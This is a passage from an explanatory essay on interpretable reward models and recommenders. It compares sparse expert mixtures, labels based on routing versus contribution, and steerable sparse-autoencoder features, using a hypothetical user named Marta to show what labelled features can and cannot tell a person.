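The sparse version scored one to three points lower than the ordinary mixture and about the same as a single scoring function. Wang and colleagues argue that it makes up for this by adapting better to new preferences. They froze the experts and retrained the router on 50 examples of a preference for one quality, such as humour or scientific rigour. Averaged over seven qualities, the sparse version's accuracy rose from 46.3% to 72.1%, while the ordinary mixture's rose from 43.9% to 53.5%.

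That is good evidence that separating the experts can help personalisation, but the size of the benefit depends on the training data. After training on LMArena, another collection of chatbot comparisons, the sparse mixture scored 79.2% after adaptation, the ordinary mixture 78.7%, and an ensemble of reward models with no specialised experts 80.0%. The seven "preferences" were also qualities of answers rather than of people. In a test with five simulated users, the sparse mixture scored 94.1% and the ordinary one 92.7%.

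The experts' labels describe types of question, so they do not describe Marta either. She cannot tell from a high weight on the mathematics expert whether the system has inferred that she likes short proofs or patient explanations.

### Labels that do not match what a feature does

In a follow-up, *Beyond Routing Weights*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) point out that a label based on routing shows which questions an expert receives, not how it compares answers. An expert can also have a high weight and make almost no difference. Suppose one expert has a weight of 0.8 and scores two answers 1.0 and 0.9, while another has a weight of 0.2 and scores them 0 and 3. Their contributions to the comparison are 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. The second expert determines which answer scores higher, although the first has four times the weight.

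The follow-up labels each expert using the answer pairs where that expert contributes most, and adapts the training to match. The table compares this with the earlier method. Label fit is the correlation between a feature's strength on new examples and a language model's judgement of whether the feature's label applies. The agreement and removal rows use the examples with the strongest signal for each expert because the labels come from those examples.

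| Measure | Larger set, by routing | Larger set, by contribution | Reddit, by routing | Reddit, by contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label fit | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Expert agrees with the whole model | 87.9% | 97.4% | 61.6% | 92.9% |
| Removing the expert changes the choice | 0.6% | 1.3% | 2.2% | 7.2% |
| Accuracy of the model | 84.4% | 83.6% | 70.4% | 68.6% |

Labels based on contribution are clearly better, though accuracy falls by another one or two points. In the removal test on the larger set, removing an expert left the model's choice unchanged in almost 99% of the examples that best represented that expert. A label can therefore describe an expert correctly even when the model would have made the same choice without that expert.

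Some labels are wrong. In the original sparse mixture, one expert was described as handling technical advice and software design, but it tended to get less weight on questions that fitted that description than on other questions. Kozaczuk and colleagues found film features that the language model had named as tastes but that responded to how much people watched. They caught these by comparing people with high activations to equally heavy viewers without them, and renamed a feature "heavy-watcher engagement axis" if both groups watched the same genres and periods. Without that check, a viewer might have tried to correct a taste that the feature did not represent.

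The labels for the shopping features may also claim more than the data supports. One label is "Premium_Dog_Food_Buyers", but the shoppers' vectors recorded only which categories they bought from and roughly how often. The labelling instructions ruled out claims about price or brand for this reason, so "premium" looks like a guess. An encoder that writes profiles makes the same kind of mistake when it infers from one prison film that a user likes prison films.

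Labels also depend on the model that writes them. When Kozaczuk and colleagues replaced Claude with Llama 3.3, most names stayed similar, but Llama gave nearly every feature a confidence score of about 0.92, so the filter no longer removed any features. In the RBD study, two language models wrote examples of repetitive and non-repetitive answers from identical instructions. Both sets looked correct, but the resulting directions were partly opposed, with a cosine of −0.25. A reader would conclude from one model's examples that the reward model penalised repetition, but might conclude from the other's that it rewarded repetition.

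Fitting a vector to different people can change its direction considerably while barely changing its predictions. RBD's developers fitted the shared direction separately to two halves of 941 people. Each direction predicted the other half's choices almost as well as the direction fitted to that half, and the two directions' scores had a correlation of 0.92. But the two directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.37, so naming a direction by its angle to a list of concepts could produce two different accounts of nearly the same behaviour.

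### Turning a feature up or down

To edit a labelled vector, Marta would change an activation and let the decoder compute the new vector. Suppose she wants more dry comedies and raises that feature's activation from 0.24 to 0.74. This adds 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8) to her vector, which becomes (1.1, 0.1). The score for the hospital comedy, at (0.5, 0.9), rises from 0.13 to 0.64. But the score for a war film at (0, 1) also rises, from −0.3 to 0.1, because the directions for comedies and war films overlap. In the real film data, pairs of features usually overlapped much less, with an average absolute cosine of 0.06 to 0.08, so such side effects should be milder.

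*From Knots to Knobs* (Spišák, Peška and colleagues, 2026) presents a recommender that allows such edits. The researchers place a sparse autoencoder between the recommender's encoder and decoder, label its features using information about the items, and propose showing these features to users or editors as a control panel. A user could turn up "love stories" before a date, or an editor could promote David Lynch to people who had shown no interest in him. The researchers report that turning up a feature steers recommendations towards its concept, and that the added autoencoder can preserve accuracy, though it does so better in some recommenders than in others.

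This design also partly solves the hidden-channel problem. The decoder receives only what the autoencoder reconstructs, so the unexplained remainder of Marta's vector no longer affects her recommendations. Kozaczuk and colleagues leave the original recommender unchanged, so the remainder still affects them, and even a small share of the variation could contain something she would object to. In both designs, features without a reliable label can also affect the recommendations.

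Wang and colleagues tested edits to their reward model by raising the weight of the expert most associated with a quality. When that expert received all the weight, more than 60% of the model's wrong choices about that quality became correct, and few correct choices became wrong. Raising the weight of a randomly chosen expert also changed many choices, so the labels explain only part of the effect. The test checked only the quality being promoted, so it did not measure whether the edits changed other qualities. With ten experts and 40 qualities, an expert associated with humour may well affect others.

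A feature's activation is weaker evidence than a change in the output. When Mamie and van den Bergh pushed a recommender's activations towards the crime genre, a classifier fully detected the shift, but the ranking of films hardly changed.

No ordinary user edits their own representation in these experiments. Wang and colleagues asked five people with at least a master's degree in computer science or linguistics to rate groups of questions and their descriptions. The raters found the sparse mixture's groups significantly more coherent than the other mixtures' groups, but did not find its descriptions significantly better. Spišák and colleagues do not list a user study among their contributions. Kozaczuk and colleagues designed their searches for companies that want to find an audience. They warn that searchable embeddings make it easier to infer sensitive facts, such as a recent birth, but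 add that a company could find and remove the features that reveal such facts, which would be difficult with an unlabelled vector.

For Marta, a panel of labelled features would have one advantage over a paragraph, because turning down "war films" doesn't depend on a model understanding the word "less", which many text-based recommenders get wrong. But activations normally can't go below zero, so she could switch off an interest in war films but not record a dislike of them, unless some feature represented avoiding them. She also couldn't add a taste that the autoencoder hadn't found, or ask for war films only when they are about families. As with a regenerated summary, the next update could overwrite her edit.

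A language model would still have written the words on the panel, and they would describe Marta less directly than a profile does. The encoder writes a profile from her own ratings, whereas a feature's label is based on the ten people with the highest activations. Marta may have a low activation for a different reason. For example, the label might be "war films" because those ten people love them, while her activation comes from her nephew's cartoons about soldiers. She would have to know how the label was made to understand why it appeared on her list.
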